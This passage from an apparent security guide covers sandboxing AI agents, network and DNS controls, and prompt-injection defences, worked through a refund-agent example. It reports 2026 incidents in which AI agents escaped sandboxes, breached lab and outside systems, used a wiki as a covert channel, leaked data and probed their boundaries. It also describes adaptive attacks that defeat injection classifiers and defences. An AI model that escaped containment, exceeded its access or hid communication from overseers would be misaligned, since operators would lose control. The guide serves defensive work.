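*AgentCgroup* (2026) seems to contradict this. Across 144 tasks, starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time, about as much as the model's reasoning, which took 40 to 45%. But most of this delay probably comes from preparing the software inside the sandbox, which is necessary under any method. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had no copy of it. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking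 the layer that held the packages.

Readie reduces this delay with snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory made after the packages have loaded. All its sandboxes use gVisor. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the time in seconds that one takes to become ready:

$$T = 0.32 + 0.0031\,S + R$$

*S* is the size of the snapshot in megabytes, and *R* is the time needed to load any packages that the snapshot lacks. A 32-megabyte snapshot that holds everything a script needs is ready in about 0.42 seconds. Loading a single large package from disk can take several seconds, so *R* can be much longer than the 0.32 seconds needed to create the sandbox. When the researchers replayed code recorded from agents working through three sets of data-analysis tasks, Readie cut the total preparation time from 1.23 hours to 0.14 hours without weakening the isolation. A company with slow sandboxes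 should therefore look at its packages before it considers weaker isolation.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for companies that run thousands of agents. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, because they were mostly waiting for the model. They kept their memory while they waited, a pattern that *TideSand* (2026) also describes. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server but only 800 microVMs, partly because each microVM can keep its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. Sharing a single copy cut peak memory use by 40% in a test. If a company had to buy four times as many servers to use microVMs, it might reasonably choose to run its less sensitive agents in containers.

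The hardware can be expensive even for a single agent. Firecracker and Kata need processor features that many rented cloud machines don't offer, because those machines are already virtual. Moore and Zenla cite January 2025 prices of more than $4 an hour for a whole physical server from Amazon, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine. Their own product doesn't need these features, so they have an interest in stressing the difference.

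Strong sandboxes can also block things developers need. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of features a developer might need. The best two passed 19, and the other three passed 12. One of the best two was SideKernel itself, so this isn't an independent ranking. A developer whose tools keep failing may well turn the sandbox off.

A script in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still send customer records to an outside server if the network rules allow the connection. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation but calls limits on network access and file writes mandatory. A company with little time should set those limits first.

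### How much of the agent to put inside

Many products apply the sandbox only to shell commands, as Codex does. NVIDIA lists several other parts of an agent that often run code outside it:

- **Hooks** are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a user submits a prompt.
- **Skills** are packages of instructions that may include scripts.
- **Local MCP servers** are those that the harness starts on its own machine.

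Tools for editing and searching files may also run outside the sandbox. If an agent can change the settings that define a hook, the harness may later run the new command with the user's full permissions, however strong the sandbox around the shell is. NVIDIA therefore advises sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts. It also says agents should never be able to change their own configuration files, even with a user's approval.

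Putting everything into one sandbox, however, leaves the harness unprotected from the code it runs. A hostile script might alter the harness, read its login for the model provider or delete its logs. DeepSeek had a milder version of this problem. Its platform keeps some of its own components inside each sandbox, and agents in training searched those components' files and logs for answers to their tasks. DeepSeek then blocked access to them, even for code with full administrator rights inside the sandbox.

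Two boundaries are safer than one. The outer boundary surrounds the whole agent and protects the rest of the company. The inner boundary surrounds the code the agent writes and protects the harness. The harness needs access to the model provider and to its own credentials, but the agent's code doesn't have to share that access. The inner boundary can be lightweight, since Sandlock adds only a few milliseconds and can set separate limits for each command and each tool on an MCP server.

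When a user runs a coding agent on a laptop, the outer boundary matters more, because the laptop may hold passwords, private documents and the source code of other projects. A business agent's own server holds less that needs protecting, but the agent's harness usually has access to valuable systems, so the inner boundary matters more.

### How long a sandbox should live

NVIDIA notes that sandboxes accumulate downloaded packages, generated scripts, saved credentials and confidential material from earlier projects, all of which may help an attacker who gets in later. An attacker may also leave something behind on purpose. If the refund agent used one sandbox all day, a malicious email at nine o'clock could lead a script to alter a shared Python file, and every refund calculated after that could be wrong. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session and warns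 that a sandbox that outlives a user's session can carry contamination to the next user.

Current systems differ in how long they keep a sandbox and whether they share or reuse it. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that coding agents commonly have a separate container for each request, while some other kinds of agent handle many requests at once in a shared one. DeepSeek's containers last a median of 17 minutes and its microVMs 16, but 1% of them last more than three hours. DeepSeek also keeps a pool of reusable containers for short calculations and cleans them between tasks as best it can. Its engineers rate these lowest for isolation. Amazon's Lambda destroys each microVM within 12 hours and never gives one customer's microVM to another.

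NVIDIA accepts either a new sandbox for each task or command, or a regular rebuild from a clean copy, such as a weekly rebuild for a virtual machine. A weekly rebuild may suit a developer who works on one project and would lose hours setting up the sandbox again. It is much too infrequent for an agent that reads emails from strangers, since an attacker could influence the agent's work for days before the next rebuild.

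A new sandbox for every command would be cleaner still, but agents save files, install packages and start services that later commands need. Sivaraman and colleagues found that agents loaded new packages after the first step in 31% of 6,833 sessions, so a new sandbox for each command would often mean reinstalling the same packages. One sandbox per task is usually a sensible compromise. Where only the files matter, Sandlock can instead set aside a command's changes until the user decides whether to keep or discard them.

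Short lifetimes mean more starts, but a company can hide the delay by keeping a few unused sandboxes ready. Lambda does this, and Agache and colleagues give a formula for the average number it needs:

**spare sandboxes = sandboxes created per second × seconds needed to create one**

Lambda needs one spare microVM if it creates eight a second and each takes 0.125 seconds to start. The retailer receives 2,000 emails a day, or 0.023 a second. With gVisor's start-up time of 0.68 seconds, the retailer would need 0.016 spare sandboxes, so one is more than enough. It would still need less than one even if all 2,000 emails arrived within an hour.

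Destroying a sandbox also destroys the evidence of what a script did in it. Investigators will want that evidence if the script tried something suspicious, so the system should copy the logs to a place the script cannot reach before deleting the sandbox.

### A sandbox for the refund scripts

The refund scripts are easy to isolate. They add up prices, subtract discounts and print an amount, so they need no network connection and only the packages that come with Python. They make few system calls, so gVisor should hardly slow them down.

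A microVM is also fast enough. Starting Kata 2,000 times a day would take about 64 minutes in total, compared with 23 for gVisor. That adds 1.2 seconds per customer, which people who have emailed about a refund won't notice. A retailer that already has suitable servers should use Kata.

If the retailer rents ordinary cloud machines, I'd argue the money is better spent elsewhere.

A physical server at $4 an hour costs $2,880 over 30 days, which is a lot for a program that adds up prices. The retailer can instead rent a small virtual machine that only runs these scripts, and start a new gVisor sandbox on it for each email. The cloud provider's virtualisation then separates the scripts from the rest of the company's systems, and gVisor separates the customers' scripts from each other.

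The harness should run on a different machine from the scripts, together with the logins for the order database and the payment system. It sends each script only the prices and discounts for one order, without the customer's name or address, and gets back a number. A script that broke out of gVisor would find no payment login on its machine. It might still stay there and interfere with later customers' refunds, so the retailer should replace the whole virtual machine with a clean copy every night.

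The number a sandboxed script returns is still untrusted. If misleading input causes a script to return a $50 refund for a $20 order, the refund is wrong even if the sandbox worked correctly. The payment system has to compare the amount with what the customer paid.

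## Limiting files and network access inside the sandbox

A sandbox enforces only the rules its administrator writes. NVIDIA requires rules that block writing outside the workspace, changing the agent's configuration files, and making network connections except to known destinations. It also recommends limiting what the agent can read.

Most of its examples are about coding agents on developers' laptops. The refund agent can follow stricter versions of the same rules because its scripts do one narrow job.

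### Writing files

An agent can create and change files freely in its workspace, and the operating system refuses writes anywhere else. Writes elsewhere are dangerous mainly because of what other programs later do with the files. When a developer opens a terminal, for example, the computer runs the commands in a settings file in the developer's home folder. If an agent can add a command to that file, the command will run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Other settings files hold web addresses, and an agent that changes an address may redirect confidential data to an attacker. An agent could also put a doctored copy of Python where the computer looks for programs.

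NVIDIA advises companies to block writes to such files even if the user approves them. The user may approve other writes outside the workspace case by case. This rule will break some ordinary software, such as package installers that keep a shared store of downloads in the home folder. The administrator can usually fix that by moving the store into the workspace.

### Protecting the agent's configuration

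Some files need protection even inside the workspace. Coding agents often keep their settings in the project folder, including standing instructions, lists of commands the agent may run without asking, and the hooks and MCP start-up commands that often run outside the sandbox. If an agent can edit the list of permitted commands, it can extend its own permissions. A line added to the standing instructions enters the prompt of every later session, even after the hostile document that led to it is gone. NVIDIA's rule is that only users may edit these files, and they must do so by hand.

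*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's reported escapes into four kinds, including the "host-trust handoff". Its example of this kind comes from the security firm Pillar Security and involves Cursor, a coding tool. The name suggests that the weak point is the host's trust in something it receives from the agent's side of the boundary.

Write protection doesn't stop malicious configuration files that arrive with a project. If someone adds a malicious hook to a shared code repository, everyone who copies the repository receives it. NVIDIA lists this among the risks that remain after a company has applied all three mandatory rules. A company can reduce this risk by running hooks inside the sandbox too, or by setting the harness to ignore a project's hooks until someone has reviewed them.

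The refund agent's settings are easier to protect. They stay on the harness's machine, where staff install them and the agent's account can only read them. The scripts' sandbox contains no copy.

### Reading files

NVIDIA recommends limits on reading files but does not treat them as mandatory. This makes sense if the network rules work, because a script can do less harm with a file it cannot send anywhere. But if a script prints a confidential file, the harness usually sends the contents to an outside model provider, even though the script has no network access.

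Read access also lets an attacker see what else is on the machine, including passwords and keys, which need their own controls. NVIDIA recommends blocking the most sensitive locations outright, allowing the few outside files the work requires, and refusing the rest unless the user approves. Ideally, the agent can read the permitted files only while the sandbox starts. For example, a coding sandbox may need the developer's terminal settings to reproduce a familiar environment, but it doesn't need to read them again after startup.

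### Network connections

The safest starting point is to block all network connections except those to named destinations. This prevents a program inside the sandbox from connecting to an attacker's server and waiting for commands, which would give the attacker remote control of the sandbox. It also prevents data theft.

A list of forbidden sites would offer poor protection, because an agent can misuse legitimate ones. In a post about outside tests of its models, OpenAI describes how GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, considered this unsanctioned and unnecessary for the task, but few administrators would have thought to forbid that service in advance.

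To enforce an allowlist, the administrator usually sends all the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, a server that checks each request before passing it on. The sandbox must have no other route to the network. Firewall rules based on IP addresses also work for services whose addresses rarely change, such as a company database. They work less well for cloud services, where addresses change and many customers may share one.

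Willison concludes that robust network proxies are harder to design than they look, based on one that OpenAI apparently used for some of its agents. The proxy let agents fetch pages from most of the web but send data only to a short list of domains. One entry on the list covered all of Microsoft's Azure blob storage, where anyone can rent space, and Willison wonders why the agents needed to write there at all. An agent also found that it could disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one, because it controlled how its own machine translated domain names into IP addresses.

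An administrator can avoid both mistakes by listing the company's own storage account instead of the whole service and by having the proxy look up every name itself. Letting agents fetch pages from any site is also risky, because the address of a requested page can carry data out, as the image address did in EchoLeak.

### DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Administrators often leave it open because so much software depends on it. But the company's DNS server can pass a lookup on to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the name in the lookup can carry information out even if the proxy blocks every web connection.

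NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS servers. This stops code from contacting an attacker's server directly, but a trusted server may still forward lookups for any domain it receives. OpenAI adopted a tighter rule after an agent exploited a DNS gap in September 2026. The Israeli news site סרוגים reports in *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* that OpenAI limited lookups to approved domains and approved record types. It also added blocks in two separate mechanisms, either of which alone should have stopped the agent.

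Many sandboxes don't need DNS. If all web traffic goes through a proxy that looks up names, the code inside the sandbox doesn't have to. The refund scripts make no network connections, so the retailer can switch DNS off for them.

### The four tiers and a sample policy

NVIDIA arranges these rules in four tiers. The table applies them to the refund agent, whose scripts and harness run on separate machines.

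| Tier | NVIDIA's rule | Refund scripts | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always refuse | Block access to critical files outside the workspace; no user can override this | No access to system settings or other customers' sandboxes | No changes to system settings |
| 2. Workspace | Allow reading and writing without approval, except for changes to configuration files | Read and write in `/work`, which disappears after each email | Read and write in `/tasks`; no changes to the agent's instructions, tools or settings anywhere |
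| 3. Named exceptions | Allow specific operations that the work needs | Read Python and its standard packages | Connect to the mailbox (read only), order database, payment system, model provider, script machine and log store (add only) |
| 4. Everything else | Refuse unless a user approves this one action | Refuse and log, including all network connections and DNS | Refuse and log |

The first tier takes priority over the others, so administrators need to write it precisely. If it blocks a whole folder of login keys, no user can make an exception for the one key that a tool needs.

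The fourth tier of NVIDIA's scheme assumes that a developer is present to approve each action separately. Nobody watches the refund agent while it works through 2,000 emails a day, so its policy blocks these actions outright. Staff can read the log later and add an exception to the third tier if the agent needs one. OpenAI advises letting operators see which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, since people may otherwise switch to tools with fewer controls.

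The policy contains no list of forbidden commands. NVIDIA considers such lists redundant when the operating system enforces the other limits, though they may help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

### What an allowlist cannot stop

A network allowlist controls which services an agent can contact, but usually not which accounts on those services receive the data. A coding agent may need to download from a code host such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account. If an attacker tricks the agent into uploading the company's source code to the attacker's account, the proxy that enforces the allowlist allows the connection because the site is approved. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy that does not decrypt it cannot distinguish an upload from a download.

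Similarly, in July 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Many AI developers would put this site, which hosts AI models and data, on an allowlist. Earlier in the year, other OpenAI agents had used a German wiki to leave messages for each other. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* concludes that an outside service can look harmless and still become an unauthorised channel.

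Email services pose the same problem, because one permitted connection can usually reach any recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them or sent anything. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If the agent had run the scripts using a mail service on its allowlist, the network rules might well have let the copies through.

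The remedy is to give the agent narrower access than the whole service allows. A company can provide a read-only internal copy of the software packages its agents need. It can replace general access to a mail service with a tool that can email only the customer whose case is open. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, as the retailer does by setting refund limits in its payment system.

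The refund agent has no mail tool, but its payment system may let it attach a note to each refund. An attacker could try to get the agent to put another customer's address in the note, which would then appear on the attacker's bank statement. The retailer can prevent this by using the same text for every note. Network rules would not stop this leak or an improper refund, because the agent must be able to contact the payment system.

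### Containment failures at AI laboratories

AI laboratories, which have far more security staff than most companies, failed several times to contain their models in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations from test machines that should have been offline but had internet access. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's DNS filtering, according to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

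Anthropic's failure was the most basic, because nobody had to defeat any control. Its prompt stated that the models had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, knew that this was false. A manager at the security company Forescout notes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the technology enforced different boundaries from those in the instructions. The false statement may have made the harm more likely, since the models mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of a simulation.

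The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An administrator can check these paths with a test program that runs inside the sandbox and tries a direct connection, a DNS lookup for an unapproved domain and an upload to each permitted service. The program needs to run in the same environment as the agent, and again whenever that environment changes.

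Such a check would not have been enough in July. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the sandbox could contact an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service had its own internet connection for downloading them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to make it send requests on their behalf. The service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An administrator therefore has to treat every service the sandbox can contact as part of the boundary and consider what an attacker could reach by taking it over.

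Repairing one route to the internet can also leave others open. OpenAI's timeline shows that it had rebuilt the package service by 8 July, but agents used another method to regain internet access through the service the same day. OpenAI has since added network controls intended to stop any single compromise from opening a path to the internet. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes plans for regular automated security testing.

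Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that these upgrades did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI had argued that the training run was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) says that one system for detecting unusual DNS activity did not cover this training environment. Another monitor raised an alert within about 15 minutes. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a person acknowledged the alert within three more minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for more than two hours.

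A test of the boundary should therefore include a harmless breach, to check whether it triggers the alarm and the agent stops. The retailer assumed it could stop its refund agent within two hours. If stopping it took two and a half hours, as 机器之心 reports it did for OpenAI, the largest loss from improper refunds would rise from $4,000 to $5,000, and a script that could reach the order lookup might collect 9,000 customers' orders instead of 7,200.

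### How far the failures apply to ordinary companies

The laboratory incidents are much weaker evidence about how often a business agent would try to break out. In the July tests and the tests at Anthropic, models were asked to attack computer systems and ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

Some of the July tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the breach were among those 198. Most business tasks don't put an agent under that kind of pressure, but the refund agent will also get some emails it can't handle, so the retailer should let it pass those to staff.

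After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and a company that builds its own harness cannot assume the same reduction. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The refund agent would handle that many emails in 12 days, but the retailer can learn very little from this rate because it comes from hacking exercises.

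In the September incident, an agent was asked to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it began looking for another way onto the web, even though the training process already penalised such behaviour. An agent may therefore probe its boundaries during ordinary work, without an attacker or an instruction to hack anything, although a model in training may behave differently from the version a company buys.

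OpenAI has seen similar behaviour outside tests and training. In July 2026, it described failures that emerged when its staff used a model that can work on long tasks. In a replay of one case with new safeguards, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and started logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. OpenAI judged the incident low severity.

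Nobody yet knows how common this is at other companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the July disclosures, which came from only two laboratories, do not establish an industry pattern, though they show the risk is real. More cases have emerged since, but the public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had written about it, although some OpenAI employees had known for weeks.

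The retailer doesn't need to know the rate to write its policy. The refund harness can contact only six named systems. If it tried to reach any other machine on the company's network, the connection would fail and the attempt would appear in the log.

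## Filtering untrusted input and training models to resist it

The sandbox and network rules limit what a hostile email can lead the refund agent to do, but the email still reaches the model. Developers therefore also try to stop the model from following the email's instructions by cleaning the incoming text, marking it as untrusted, ranking it below other instructions, screening it with a second model, or training the main model on attacks. All these methods can make attacks fail more often, but how much they help depends heavily on the attacker. Two published defences let through about 1% of a fixed set of attacks and more than 95% of attacks that researchers had tuned to beat them.

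### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it keeps a customer's text separate from the command. David C of the NCSC points out that the fixes for other well-known flaws also separate data from instructions. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory with their purpose.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. According to David C, detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over data and highlighting data are all attempts to add that separation. These methods change how likely a model is to follow instructions in an email. Developers can estimate that likelihood only by trying attacks they already know or can think of.

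He therefore tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model at all. He also worries that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. The comparison may be too hopeful, because agent developers have no complete fix to adopt, as website developers did.

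His argument is about guarantees, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks can become.

### How researchers test a defence

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the common benchmark. It places an agent in simulated workplaces with email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. The original version has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants a summary of unread emails, but an attacker has planted an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked, so the result doesn't depend on another AI model's judgement.

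The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Researchers usually also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because a defence that blocked everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

AgentDojo describes its attacks as relatively simple. A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative once developers have designed defences around it. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs or optimises it against the particular defence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025).

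In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposes an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model writes variations on earlier attempts. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

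These figures are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. When they attacked classifiers, their program also received the classifier's confidence score after each try. They warn against ranking the defences by these results because each was tested differently.

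An attacker targeting the refund agent would get less feedback, but would still learn which emails worked, because the retailer's software sends a confirmation whenever a refund goes through. An attacker who can guess which model and filter the retailer uses can also test attacks on a private copy of them.

### Cleaning the input

ASD's ACSC recommends validating and sanitising everything an agent reads. For the refund agent, an ordinary program could convert each email to the plain text a person would see. It would remove white text on a white background, invisible characters and HTML comments, and refuse attachments a refund doesn't need. This would stop the attack in David C's example, where a candidate hid an instruction in his CV. Staff who later investigate a complaint would also see the same text the model received.

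Validation works best on fields with a narrow format. An order number that must be ten digits cannot contain an instruction. But a complaint about a broken kettle can be any length and use any words, so the retailer cannot validate it the same way.

Attackers also don't need to hide their instructions, which may go unnoticed in plain view because nobody at the retailer reads most of the 2,000 emails. David C advises against relying on deleting suspicious phrases, because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.

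### Marking untrusted text

A harness can put labels around an email and tell the model that everything between them is data. Microsoft calls a group of such techniques spotlighting. David C says that they make injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside content can help. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

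AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching about 1% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

The labels show the model where text came from, but many attacks don't depend on hiding their origin. Attackers often present the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user wants. For example, an email could present an improper order lookup as a routine part of issuing a refund. Repeating the user's request doesn't help in these cases, because the model is still trying to carry out that request.

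Marking costs almost nothing, so the retailer might as well do it. It shouldn't count on it against anyone who has time to experiment.

### Ranking instructions

An instruction hierarchy sets which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's, and text from tools and documents comes last. AI companies train models to follow this order, and ASD's ACSC advises developers to structure prompts around it.

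The hierarchy works best when a user openly tries to override a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts in the company's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that the preceding generation also resisted direct attacks better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

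Outside content is harder to handle partly because an agent often has to act on it. The refund agent has to do what customers ask, within limits. If the retailer's instructions cap refunds at $50 and a customer emails to demand $500, the hierarchy puts the retailer's cap first. But if the customer requests a $40 refund that isn't owed, no higher instruction forbids it, and the model has to judge whether the claim is true. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a model that ignored all outside instructions would fail some of the benchmark's tasks.

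Attackers can also fake authority by making part of an email look like a message from the developer. Nasr and colleagues' program often did this to defeat models trained to separate instructions from data. A harness can delete from the email the exact markers it uses for real developer messages, but this would not remove an imitation written in ordinary words.

### Screening with a classifier

An injection classifier is a second model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely the text is to contain an attack. The harness blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model.

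Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious prompts, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. The search program's attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other three. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes about company policy, so a classifier could have caught them only by also blocking many real notes. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem.

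Other detectors rely on something the attacker doesn't know. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags it, because the call probably came from the document, not the user. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When the researchers provided that information, the program found attacks that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

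Even a classifier that nobody attacks makes mistakes. Suppose the retailer's has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags one in every hundred harmless emails:

**2,000 emails a day × 1% = 20 harmless emails stopped a day**

If two of the day's emails were real attacks and the classifier caught both, staff would receive 22 flagged emails, 20 of them harmless. Checking them at three minutes each would take a little over an hour. Staff may also become careless when almost every alarm is false. Lowering the threshold to catch subtler attacks would add false alarms, and so would a second classifier. If the second one also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, there would be about 40 false alarms a day.

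The retailer can limit the harm from these errors by sending flagged emails to staff instead of deleting them. The customer then waits a few hours for a refund, which is a minor annoyance. The same false-alarm rate would be much more disruptive for a coding agent that reads thousands of files and stops at each alarm.

### Training models to resist attacks

In adversarial training, a developer exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for ignoring them. The result depends on where the attacks come from.

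Early versions of this training used attacks prepared in advance or generated by fairly weak methods. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. StruQ, another such defence, failed in every case they tried. They note that image-recognition researchers had already found that training gave meaningful resistance only when they kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used.

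OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defenders. It was rewarded for successful attacks, and they were rewarded for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack, which plants fake reasoning in the prompt, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI also says the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer, which matters because a model that refuses more work can look more secure than it is.

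All these figures come from OpenAI, and the attacker in the first test had also helped train the model. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, its newer model, Astra, resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from an earlier 96.23%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, Astra's failure rate was about a third of Sol's. The two tests count failures differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gains against a company's own attackers can overstate gains against outside attackers.

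OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers by having it and them attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios not used in its training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found people more successful than their programs, so automated attacks may have improved considerably, although the two comparisons used different models and tasks.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a job similar to the refund agent's. After practicing on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but others may be able to build something like it.

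### A public competition

Gray Swan also tested models against human attackers in a public competition, which it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

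The competition had 41 scenarios. In one, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action and an AI model judged that the agent's final answer concealed it. A company that reviews only an agent's own account of its work would miss attacks like these, so it also needs to check the recorded actions.

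Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that used business tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. The refund agent belongs to the first group, the most vulnerable of the three. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a science test was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, and that relationship could have been chance.

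Successful attacks also carried over from one model to another. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time when replayed. Attacks that had beaten other models worked on Opus 4.5 much less often, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, did. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The retailer therefore gains little protection from keeping its choice of model secret.

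The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call the model had to make, while a stranger who emails the retailer knows much less. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off, and the one model tested both ways was somewhat more resistant with it on. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to succeed.

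In another respect, the averages may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. They include many attempts by beginners, while a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

All 13 models are now old, but the competition continues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a public bug bounty for prompt injection attacks on complete agents, as companies deploy them. The bounty's results should be more useful to a buyer than tests of a model alone.

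### Reading the newest system cards

AI companies publish test results for each major model in a system card, and several recent cards include a Gray Swan benchmark built from attacks. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The row for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and is based on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

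| Model | Published by | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
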